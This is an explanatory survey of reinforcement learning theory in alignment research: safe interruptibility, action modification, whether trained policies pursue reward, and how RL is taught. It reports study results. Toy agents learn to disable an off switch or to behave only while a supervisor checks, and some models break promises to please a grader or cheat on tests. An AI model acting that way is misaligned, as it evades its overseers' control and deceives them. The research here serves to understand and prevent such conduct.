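Alignment researchers study whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Several of their arguments start from the update rules in the earlier sections, because knowing what an algorithm reinforces may let us predict how a trained agent will treat an off switch, a supervisor or its own reward. Some of these arguments are theorems about tables of values, while others are informal and concern neural networks, where the mathematics is a weaker guide.

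### Interrupting a learning agent

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers care more about fetching. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this example to introduce a more general worry, that an agent that loses reward when people interrupt it may learn to prevent interruptions, for instance by disabling its shutdown button.

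"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. During the interruption, the operator's rule determines the actions, and the learning algorithm records them as the agent's. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for a future without interruptions.

Tabular Q-learning has this property because its update uses the highest value in the next state, which is the same whether or not the operator forces the next action. Interruptions only change which entries the agent updates. Sarsa instead learns from the action a′ that follows, so if the operator forces a′, any loss from the interruption lowers the value of the action before it.

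Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state task with γ = 0.5 to prove that Sarsa fails. In s₁, one action pays 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while the other pays 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂ the agent can earn 1 again, unless the operator forces an action that pays 0. Without interruptions, going to s₂ is worth 2 and staying in s₁ forever is worth 1.8. If the operator intervenes in s₂ at least half the time, going there is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in s₁, while Q-learning still learns to go to s₂. To repair Sarsa, the update needs only to draw a′ from the agent's own policy, even when the operator forced a different action.

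The guarantee holds only if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if the operator always intervenes in some state. The agent must therefore sometimes ignore an interruption. On one schedule that works, after n visits to a state, the agent ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n, and when it does, it explores with probability 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, it ignores one interruption in 100 and explores on one interrupted visit in 10,000.

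The result also depends on what the algorithm records. If the robot's log shows that it chose "fetch" and then received no reward, even Q-learning will estimate the value of fetching as 0.5. With function approximation, interruptions also change how often each state appears in the data, which can change the fitted values or make learning diverge.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy, such as REINFORCE, can be made safely interruptible. The ordinary REINFORCE update offers no protection, because it credits each action with the return that followed, so reward lost to an interruption reduces the credit given to earlier actions. Developers train language models with policy gradients, so the result that Q-learning is safely interruptible does not carry over to them.

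### When someone overrides the chosen action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. They add to the MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. The rule may depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor tests the policy in a simulation before letting the agent act.

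In an ordinary MDP, a policy that maximises total reward also satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. When someone modifies the agent's actions, maximising reward and satisfying the equation can lead to different policies. Langlois and Everitt compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those that earn more reward. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action that occurred.

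The algorithms were tested on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | Modifications it allows for | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | none | no | yes |
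| Virtual Sarsa | none | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | those at later steps | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | all | yes | no |

Q-learning drinks the whisky for the same reason it leaves the switch alone: its update doesn't account for changes to the agent's actions. Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently because their updates use different next actions. Earlier researchers attributed the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

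In a third task, the agent can fool its supervisor. The agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one. Doing the job properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent enters the real job, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives a penalty of 3. One time in ten, the agent lands in the job it did not choose.

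Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

| Algorithm | Job chosen | In the simulation | In the real job | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | real | behaves | exploits | 2.7 |

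Choosing the real job and behaving properly in both would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more with a policy that behaves properly only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's policy is preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious. Random variation and selection for total reward were enough to produce the evolution strategy's policy, which contains no model of the supervisor and no plan to deceive.

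### The argument that reward is not the target

Langlois and Everitt show that some algorithms do not maximise reward when actions are modified. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued more broadly that trained policies generally do not aim at reward. Many people had expected a very capable agent to pursue the reward signal, perhaps by seizing the button that delivers it. Turner's argument concerned model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

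Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led the robot to pick up the rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. In Turner's view, knowing this gives the robot no motive to press the button, because training has never reinforced decisions made in order to get it pressed. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

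The REINFORCE update supports the central step of this argument. In α(r − b)∇ log π_θ(a|s), the reward scales a change to the parameters after the agent has acted. The policy does not need to receive the reward as an input or represent it. The two-action agent from the section on REINFORCE has a single parameter and no concepts, yet it can learn to collect nearly all the available reward, so a high score is not evidence that a policy aims at reward.

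Turner also argued that convergence theorems give no reason to expect reward-seeking. The theorems for Q-learning and REINFORCE rely on the agent trying every action infinitely often. A method that is sure to find the best policy under that condition will find a large reward however remote it is, so a person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine. People do not, because they never try most of the actions open to them.

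A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the theorem for tabular REINFORCE applies to pressing the button. But if the policy presses it in one episode out of a billion, a training run of a million episodes has a 0.1 per cent chance of including even one press. The theorem describes the limit of training, so we can infer almost nothing from it about such a run.

Another common argument was that training must produce policies that aim for reward because it selects policies for high reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, and the training data fit both aims equally well.

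Policy gradients can make an agent more likely to take actions it has never tried, although people often say they only reweight actions the agent has sampled. Under a softmax policy, an action that does worse than the baseline loses probability to all its alternatives, including untried ones. If the policy is stored as a table, a very rare alternative gains very little this way. In a neural network, different situations share the same weights, so a reward in one can make an untried action more likely in another. An agent that has learned to press scoring buttons in several games might press a new one the first time it sees it.

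### Objections and a partial concession

One objection to Turner's argument is that "model-free" describes the training algorithm, not the network it produces. The gradient moves the weights in a direction that raises expected reward, and the resulting network may itself plan ahead, possibly with reward as its goal. The policy gradient theorem doesn't rule this out. The objection shows that reward-seeking is possible, which Turner had already accepted, but not that it is likely.

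Pretraining makes reward-seeking more likely, because a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner had pictured an agent that starts training with no idea of reward, and asked why it would think "if this leads to reward, do it" any sooner than "if this makes the wall blue, do it". In 2025 he conceded that he had not understood that models learn about reward in pretraining, and he acknowledged that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not become a model's main aim without deliberate encouragement.

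By December 2025 many people thought Turner had been proved wrong, because language models often cheated on coding tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner replied that month that in this kind of "reward hacking" the model finds an unintended way to satisfy the task, which doesn't require it to pursue the reward signal. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* draws a related distinction between training that reinforces bad behaviour because a faulty reward function scores it highly and a model cheating on a task described in its prompt. The two often occur together but need different remedies.

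Turner also cited an Anthropic experiment that led a model step by step towards tampering with its reward function. The model rewrote the function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but a model could seek reward by ordinary means, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had a reliable test for that.

One response to Turner was that models like OpenAI's o3 seem to have the goal "solve the task", where "solved" means something closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Such a model might cause much of the trouble people feared from reward-seekers without pursuing the reward signal itself.

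### Which motives survive training

If reward does not determine what a policy aims at, the same training could produce several different motives. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed a way to compare these motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They consider "cognitive patterns", meaning any computations in the model that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern reinforced. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was to arise, much as a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior.

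Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Very different motives could earn the maximum:

| Motive | Why it scores well | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | it aims at the score directly | keeps following whatever seems to be scored |
| A long-term goal that requires being deployed | a high score is a means to deployment | seeks power when it can |
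| A mixture of narrow drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | together they cover everything that earns reward | depends on the mixture, and may look much like training |

An agent with the motive developers want usually scores slightly lower than the agents in the table. If a test is wrong, an agent that cares about correct code will fail it, while the agents in the table will pass. The intended motive may still survive, since training rarely reaches the maximum score and that motive may start with an advantage.

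Developers also test models before release, which adds another round of selection. For instance, they can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. This test detects a model that pursues reward, because it accepts the offer, but misses one that pursues deployment, because it refuses. Such screening can therefore favour the second, more dangerous kind of model.

The model's account of reinforcement nearly restates the policy gradient. Its account of starting likelihoods is much less certain, because nobody has measured them and general arguments about them conflict. A single broad aim such as reward may be simpler for a network to represent, but narrow habits are faster to compute.

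Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that the order of events in training may matter. If a model is penalised for its first clumsy attempts to cheat, it may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Comparing motives by their best possible score then gives the wrong answer. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls a similar effect "rich-get-richer", because the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. The three-action example in the previous section, where exact gradients stayed near the second-best action for thousands of updates, is a simple case of this.

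### How fast a way of reasoning spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026) puts the selection argument into equations. Here reward-seeking means reasoning explicitly about how to get reward and then acting on that reasoning. For one kind of task, let p = sigmoid(θ) be the share of attempts that contain such reasoning. Let R₁ be the average reward of those attempts and R₀ the average reward of the others. Then:

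J = p R₁ + (1 − p) R₀

∂J/∂θ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Policy-gradient updates strengthen reward-seeking in proportion to its reward advantage and, while it is rare, to how often it already occurs. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 per cent of attempts and earns a reward of 0.6, while other behaviour earns 0.4. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, reward-seeking would reach half of all attempts after about 5,400 updates. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it would need about 50,600.

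These figures assume that R₀ stays at 0.4. In practice, the model also gets better at the task without thinking about reward, so the toy model makes R₀ a sigmoid of its own parameter, which the gradient also raises. In this example, R₀ reaches 0.6 after 33 updates. By then, reward-seeking has grown from 1 per cent to 1.003 per cent and lost its advantage.

Training on many kinds of task can change the result. Suppose there are N kinds, each with its own skill to learn, while the tendency to reason about reward is common to all of them. If every round includes one update for each kind of task, each skill gets one update per round and the shared tendency gets N. With R₁ held at 0.6, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts before the skills catch up if N is above about 310. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at 0.1 per cent, this threshold rises about tenfold, to roughly 3,060. *Physics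 of RL* finds the same pattern in simulations, where the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

The conclusion depends heavily on what transfers between tasks. If task skills transferred as well as reward-seeking does, both would get N updates per round and diversity would give reward-seeking no advantage. The toy model also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that practicing one approach does not improve the other. The post suggests measuring transfer and reward advantages in small language models first, because both would be very hard to isolate in a large training run.

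### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and a model that aims to be helpful behave identically as long as the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's answers, rewards helpful behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour.

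In one experiment, two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one kind of behaviour and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. The documents never described how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's.

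The researchers used training to teach the preference because models often recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They also needed an opposing party because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too.

The most striking result concerns honesty. In a coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish without it. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint, meaning saved versions of the model, from a training run of o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each figure is the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

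| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly did what the grader would reward, whether the grader favoured honesty or dishonesty. It had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87 per cent doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. Only the documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all draw attention to honesty. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify records, this difference was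 again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

Højmark and colleagues ran a broader test on four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless matters of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. On average, models followed the grader more as training went on, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or an invented European law. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better. However, the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four sets that the researchers examined most closely.

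To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Learning to cheat had raised the average difference in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

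### How far the evidence goes

The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. This weighs against any reading of Turner's argument in which trained models have no interest in reward. It does not show that reward is such a model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to another goal, and their test cannot distinguish this from pleasing the grader for its own sake. The test also cannot rule out that the model's goal is to solve the task and that it treats the grader as the authority on what counts as solved.

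The selection argument predicts this growth between checkpoints if reward-seeking earned more reward during training. But the study did not measure whether it did, so it does not test the toy model. It also covers only one training run, mostly on short coding tasks. The released o3 went through further training and may behave differently, although OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also tended to favor what the grader would reward before anyone trained it to cheat.

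Some documents may also have been more convincing than others. Højmark and colleagues argue that this could distort the result for any one checkpoint but not the change between checkpoints, which is true only if a flaw in the documents affects early and late checkpoints equally. They examined several other explanations, including later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the trend.

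Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler way to look for reward-seeking, but it seems less sensitive. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run mentioned the grader in 30 and 32 per cent of transcripts, so this measure barely distinguished them. A model can also act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

In online discussion of the study, one reader asked whether the method works only because no developer has yet trained models to resist it. One of the researchers replied that invented documents may stop working on more capable models, which could notice that the information is false. Another reader suggested finding the network's representations of the grader and checking whether suppressing them changes behaviour. Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Fable 5. Suppressing them lowered the model's reward in training, but it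 mostly changed habits of style and presentation.

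## How the methods are taught to alignment researchers

People entering alignment research learn the methods from a textbook, a bootcamp or lectures on language models. Many of these sources omit details of the update rules that several arguments in the previous section depend on, such as which next action an update uses or whether the agent tries every action infinitely often.

### Sutton and Barto's textbook

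Sutton and Barto start with tabular methods in Chapters 2 to 8, which cover tasks small enough to store one value per state or action. Chapter 6 introduces TD prediction, Sarsa and Q-learning. Function approximation begins in Chapter 9, and Chapter 11 covers off-policy divergence and the deadly triad. Policy gradients are not covered until Chapter 13, on page 321.

The preface to the second edition of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* recommends the first ten chapters as the core of a one-semester course and calls Chapter 6, on temporal-difference learning, the most important. A student who stops after Chapter 10 does not reach the material on divergence or policy gradients. Chapter 11, which covers divergence, is also marked with an asterisk, meaning that readers can skip it the first time through. The book avoids a theorem-and-proof format. Its table of contents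 does not list PPO or learning from human preferences, and the closest section, on designing reward signals, begins on page 469.

University courses often follow this order. Charles University's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* course covers TD, Sarsa and Q-learning in its second lecture, and the slides include a proof that value iteration converges.

### From Spinning Up to ARENA

In 2018 OpenAI published Spinning Up in Deep RL, a free online course that went from basic definitions almost straight to the policy gradient, without having students work through tabular methods first. It derived the log-derivative trick and baselines and included short programs for algorithms such as TRPO and PPO.

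ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that lasts four to five weeks and takes about 30 people at a time. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) traces the curriculum to a bootcamp run by Redwood Research and a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton. Like the Redwood bootcamp, ARENA relies more on exercises than on reading. One week covers reinforcement learning. In 2023, ARENA spent seven days on basic theory, tabular methods, deep Q-networks, PPO and training on human feedback.

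The reinforcement learning topics ARENA listed for its ninth round, in October and November 2026, were the fundamentals, the basic policy gradient, PPO, training on human feedback, training on automatically checked answers, and GRPO. The list no longer includes deep Q-networks, which earlier rounds in 2026 taught.

Students write the algorithms themselves. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Reinforcement learning foundations*, an unofficial guide to the exercises, they begin with policy iteration on a small grid where the agent moves in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time. Raising the penalty for each step from 0.04 to 1 changes the best route from a detour around a trap to a path beside it. Students then write Q-learning and Sarsa agents. They check their code against two reference agents, one that acts at random and a "cheater" that uses the true probabilities to act optimally.

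The lectures cover theory more quickly. Quarel's (2023) *Reinforcement Learning Basics Any% Speedrun* goes from one-state problems through the Bellman equation, TD(0), Sarsa, Q-learning and deep Q-networks to policy gradients and PPO in about 60 slides. The slides are a draft, and ARENA has since revised its material, but they show what students tend to miss in a fast course.

Quarel states that Sarsa and Q-learning both converge to the optimal action values under "niceness" conditions, but the conditions differ. Q-learning can keep exploring at a constant rate, while Sarsa's exploration has to decrease toward zero. On a final slide, Quarel gives the standard step-size conditions and notes that a constant step size violates them, but does not mention exploration.

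Six slides after the Q-learning theorem, a neural network replaces the table, so the theorem no longer applies. Quarel recommends a second copy of the weights "for stability" without showing an example of instability. The introduction to policy gradients also presents the policy as converging to the optimal one, which may not happen when states share parameters.

One step in the derivation of PPO replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio itself, and the slide justifies this with "log is monotonic/Jensens theorem/idk". Neither reason works in general. The replacement is valid for small steps because both expressions have the same gradient at the old policy:

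∇(π_θ/π_old) = ∇π_θ/π_old = ∇ log π_θ, when π_θ = π_old

### Courses that start from language models

Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on learning from human feedback, starts from a trained reward model and a language model to improve. The basic update is:

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

In the policy-gradient formula, Ψ measures how good the outcome was. Lambert lists six choices for Ψ, from the total reward to the advantage and the TD error, then derives the formula with the log-derivative trick and shows why baselines leave the average gradient unchanged. REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO come next, and differ in their choice of Ψ and how they limit the update. The next lecture implements the algorithms in code. Chapter 6 of Lambert's book follows the same order.

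Vu (2026), in *Post-training (cont'd)*, takes a similar approach in a Virginia Tech course on frontier AI systems. The slides start with the stages of training on human feedback, then cover the log-derivative trick, REINFORCE, RLOO and PPO, and introduce the TD error and GAE near the end. Vu compares the reward model to a teacher who grades an essay, and the critic to the student's own expectation of the grade.

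Both courses teach TD only as a way to estimate advantages. Students do not fill in a table of values, prove that the values converge, or see off-policy learning diverge.

Many newcomers do not derive these methods themselves. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course of reading, writing and discussion that surveys training on human feedback alongside other safety techniques. Students need to know only the basics of how language models are trained. BlueDot has taught more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022. ARENA admits about 30 people per round, but it also publishes its exercises for self-study and helps people find study groups.

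### What each order reveals and hides

A student who starts with tabular methods can compare every estimate with the exact answer, which makes it easier to see why a bootstrapped target is biased at first, why exploration matters, and how Sarsa and Q-learning learn different values from the same experience. These points matter for reading alignment research. For example, the result that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not is hard to understand for someone who has never compared the two updates.

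However, the convergence guarantees hold only for tables. The Q-learning update looks almost the same with a neural network, so a student may assume that the guarantees still apply. Starting with tables does not by itself correct this, since the textbook covers divergence late and Quarel's slides omit it. This order also delays learned rewards, which Sutton and Barto's textbook does not cover.

Starting from the log-derivative trick gets students to current practice much faster. The derivation takes about a page, does not need the Markov property, and applies directly to a language model. But it proves only that the gradient estimate is right on average. It does not guarantee that training will reach a good policy, and it does not reveal that a poor critic can reverse the direction of the average update. Lambert warns that a badly trained critic makes advantage estimates unreliable, but a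 student who has never trained one by TD has little basis for judging how serious this is.

Leaving out off-policy divergence is easier to defend in a course on language models. Lambert covers only methods that collect fresh data from the current policy, and trains the critic on observed returns, so bootstrapping does not affect the critic's learning. Lambert also argues that in most training on human feedback, the quality of the data and the reward matters more than the choice of algorithm. The direct route makes sense for someone who needs to train a model soon, but someone who wants to assess arguments about what training produces should work through the tabular methods too.

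### A dispute over wording

Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Critics object that readers take this as a claim about trained agents' goals. That reading is mistaken if Turner is right that reward need not be a trained policy's goal.

Defenders reply that the phrase describes the training objective. People say that linear regression minimises squared error, and nobody concludes that the fitted line wants small errors. The textbook partly supports this defence. Soon after the definition, Sutton and Barto warn that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods and a field, and that failing to separate problems from methods causes many confusions. But the preface to the first edition, reprinted in the second, describes the basic idea as "a learning system that wants something". This describes the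 learner, so critics can fairly object to the book's language, though not to its mathematics.

Teachers have adopted some of this language. Quarel's slides, under the heading "Objective of the Agent", give the goal as maximising the return. They also quote Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward, and add that reward alone can communicate any desired behaviour. These claims are about what designers can express, but they are easy to confuse with claims about what agents pursue. Lambert's summary, that the update makes actions more likely when they lead to better outcomes, is safer because it is true whether or not the policy aims at reward. No study seems to have tested whether the wording affects what students believe about trained agents.

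### Evidence on what works

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from ARENA's surveys. Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the programme. The table gives the averages for ARENA 7.0, with 29 participants in January and February 2026, and ARENA 8.0, with 26 in May and June:

| Skill | 7.0 before | 7.0 after | 8.0 before | 8.0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning overall | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
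| Building a deep Q-network agent | 6.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

Participants in both rounds felt they had learned a lot, and they rated their ability to build a particular agent above their knowledge of the subject. But these are self-ratings from people who had passed a coding test and an interview, and there was no control group or follow-up. Some participants in 8.0 said afterwards that they had underrated themselves at the start, which would exaggerate the gains.

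In the January round, participants estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken them three weeks. The estimated saving in time may reflect motivation as much as teaching. One participant in ARENA 8.0 said that the main benefit was having the structure to do the work at all.

The most specific feedback on how the methods are taught comes from ARENA's 2023 survey, which only 16 people answered. McDougall and O'Rourke report that participants gave the reinforcement learning chapter a median of 6 out of 10 for how well its material was structured, compared with 9 for the chapter on transformers and interpretability. Participants who had come to learn about training on human feedback wanted to build more of it from scratch, because ready-made libraries hid important details. McDougall and O'Rourke planned to add more of this work in response, but they also attributed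 the low ratings to the material having been tested less.

This feedback supports writing the algorithms by hand, but it does not show which order of teaching is better. No course appears to have compared the two orders, or to have tested whether its students can say when a convergence theorem applies.

### A short study path

Three small exercises cover much of what the fast courses omit. Each takes a few dozen lines of code and has known answers to check against.

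Students can implement TD(0) and Monte Carlo estimation for Sutton's seven-state random walk and check the first updates against the earlier table. They can then update only the middle state's estimate, once per walk, towards the final outcome. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate should keep moving around 0.5 with a typical error of about 0.11. A step size of 0.01 reduces this to about 0.035. With step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the typical error should be about 0.005 after 10,000 walks. The exercise shows students what bootstrapping changes and why convergence with probability one needs shrinking steps.

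In this exercise, state A leads to state B with no reward, and their estimated values are w and 2w. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update from A should increase w by 8 per cent. The episode ends at B, also with no reward, so updates from B reduce w. One update from B after every six from A makes w shrink by about 5 per cent per round, but one after every seven makes it grow by about 3 per cent. Only the mix of data differs between the two cases, so it alone determines whether learning is stable. If A and B instead have separate entries in a table, starting at 10 and 20, and only A is updated, its value settles at 18 rather than growing forever. The true value is zero, which shows why even tabular guarantees require visits to every state.

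Students can train a two-action policy with REINFORCE, first with rewards of 1 and 0, then with 11 and 10. They run each case with and without a baseline and compare the spread of the gradient estimates. Next, they replace the rewards of 1 and 0 with a faulty reward model that scores the better action 1 and the worse one 1.1. Training now drives the policy towards the worse action, and the true reward falls towards zero, even though each update is correct on average for the reward model's scores.

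In the last step, students train the agent on the original rewards until it takes the better action 99 per cent of the time. They then stop the updates, swap the two rewards, and let the agent act. It keeps choosing the same action, which now gives no reward, because the reward can change this policy only through the updates. If exact gradient updates then resume with a step size of 0.1, the agent needs about 1,080 of them before it chooses both actions equally often. The exercise distinguishes the reward's role in training from any goal the agent might have.
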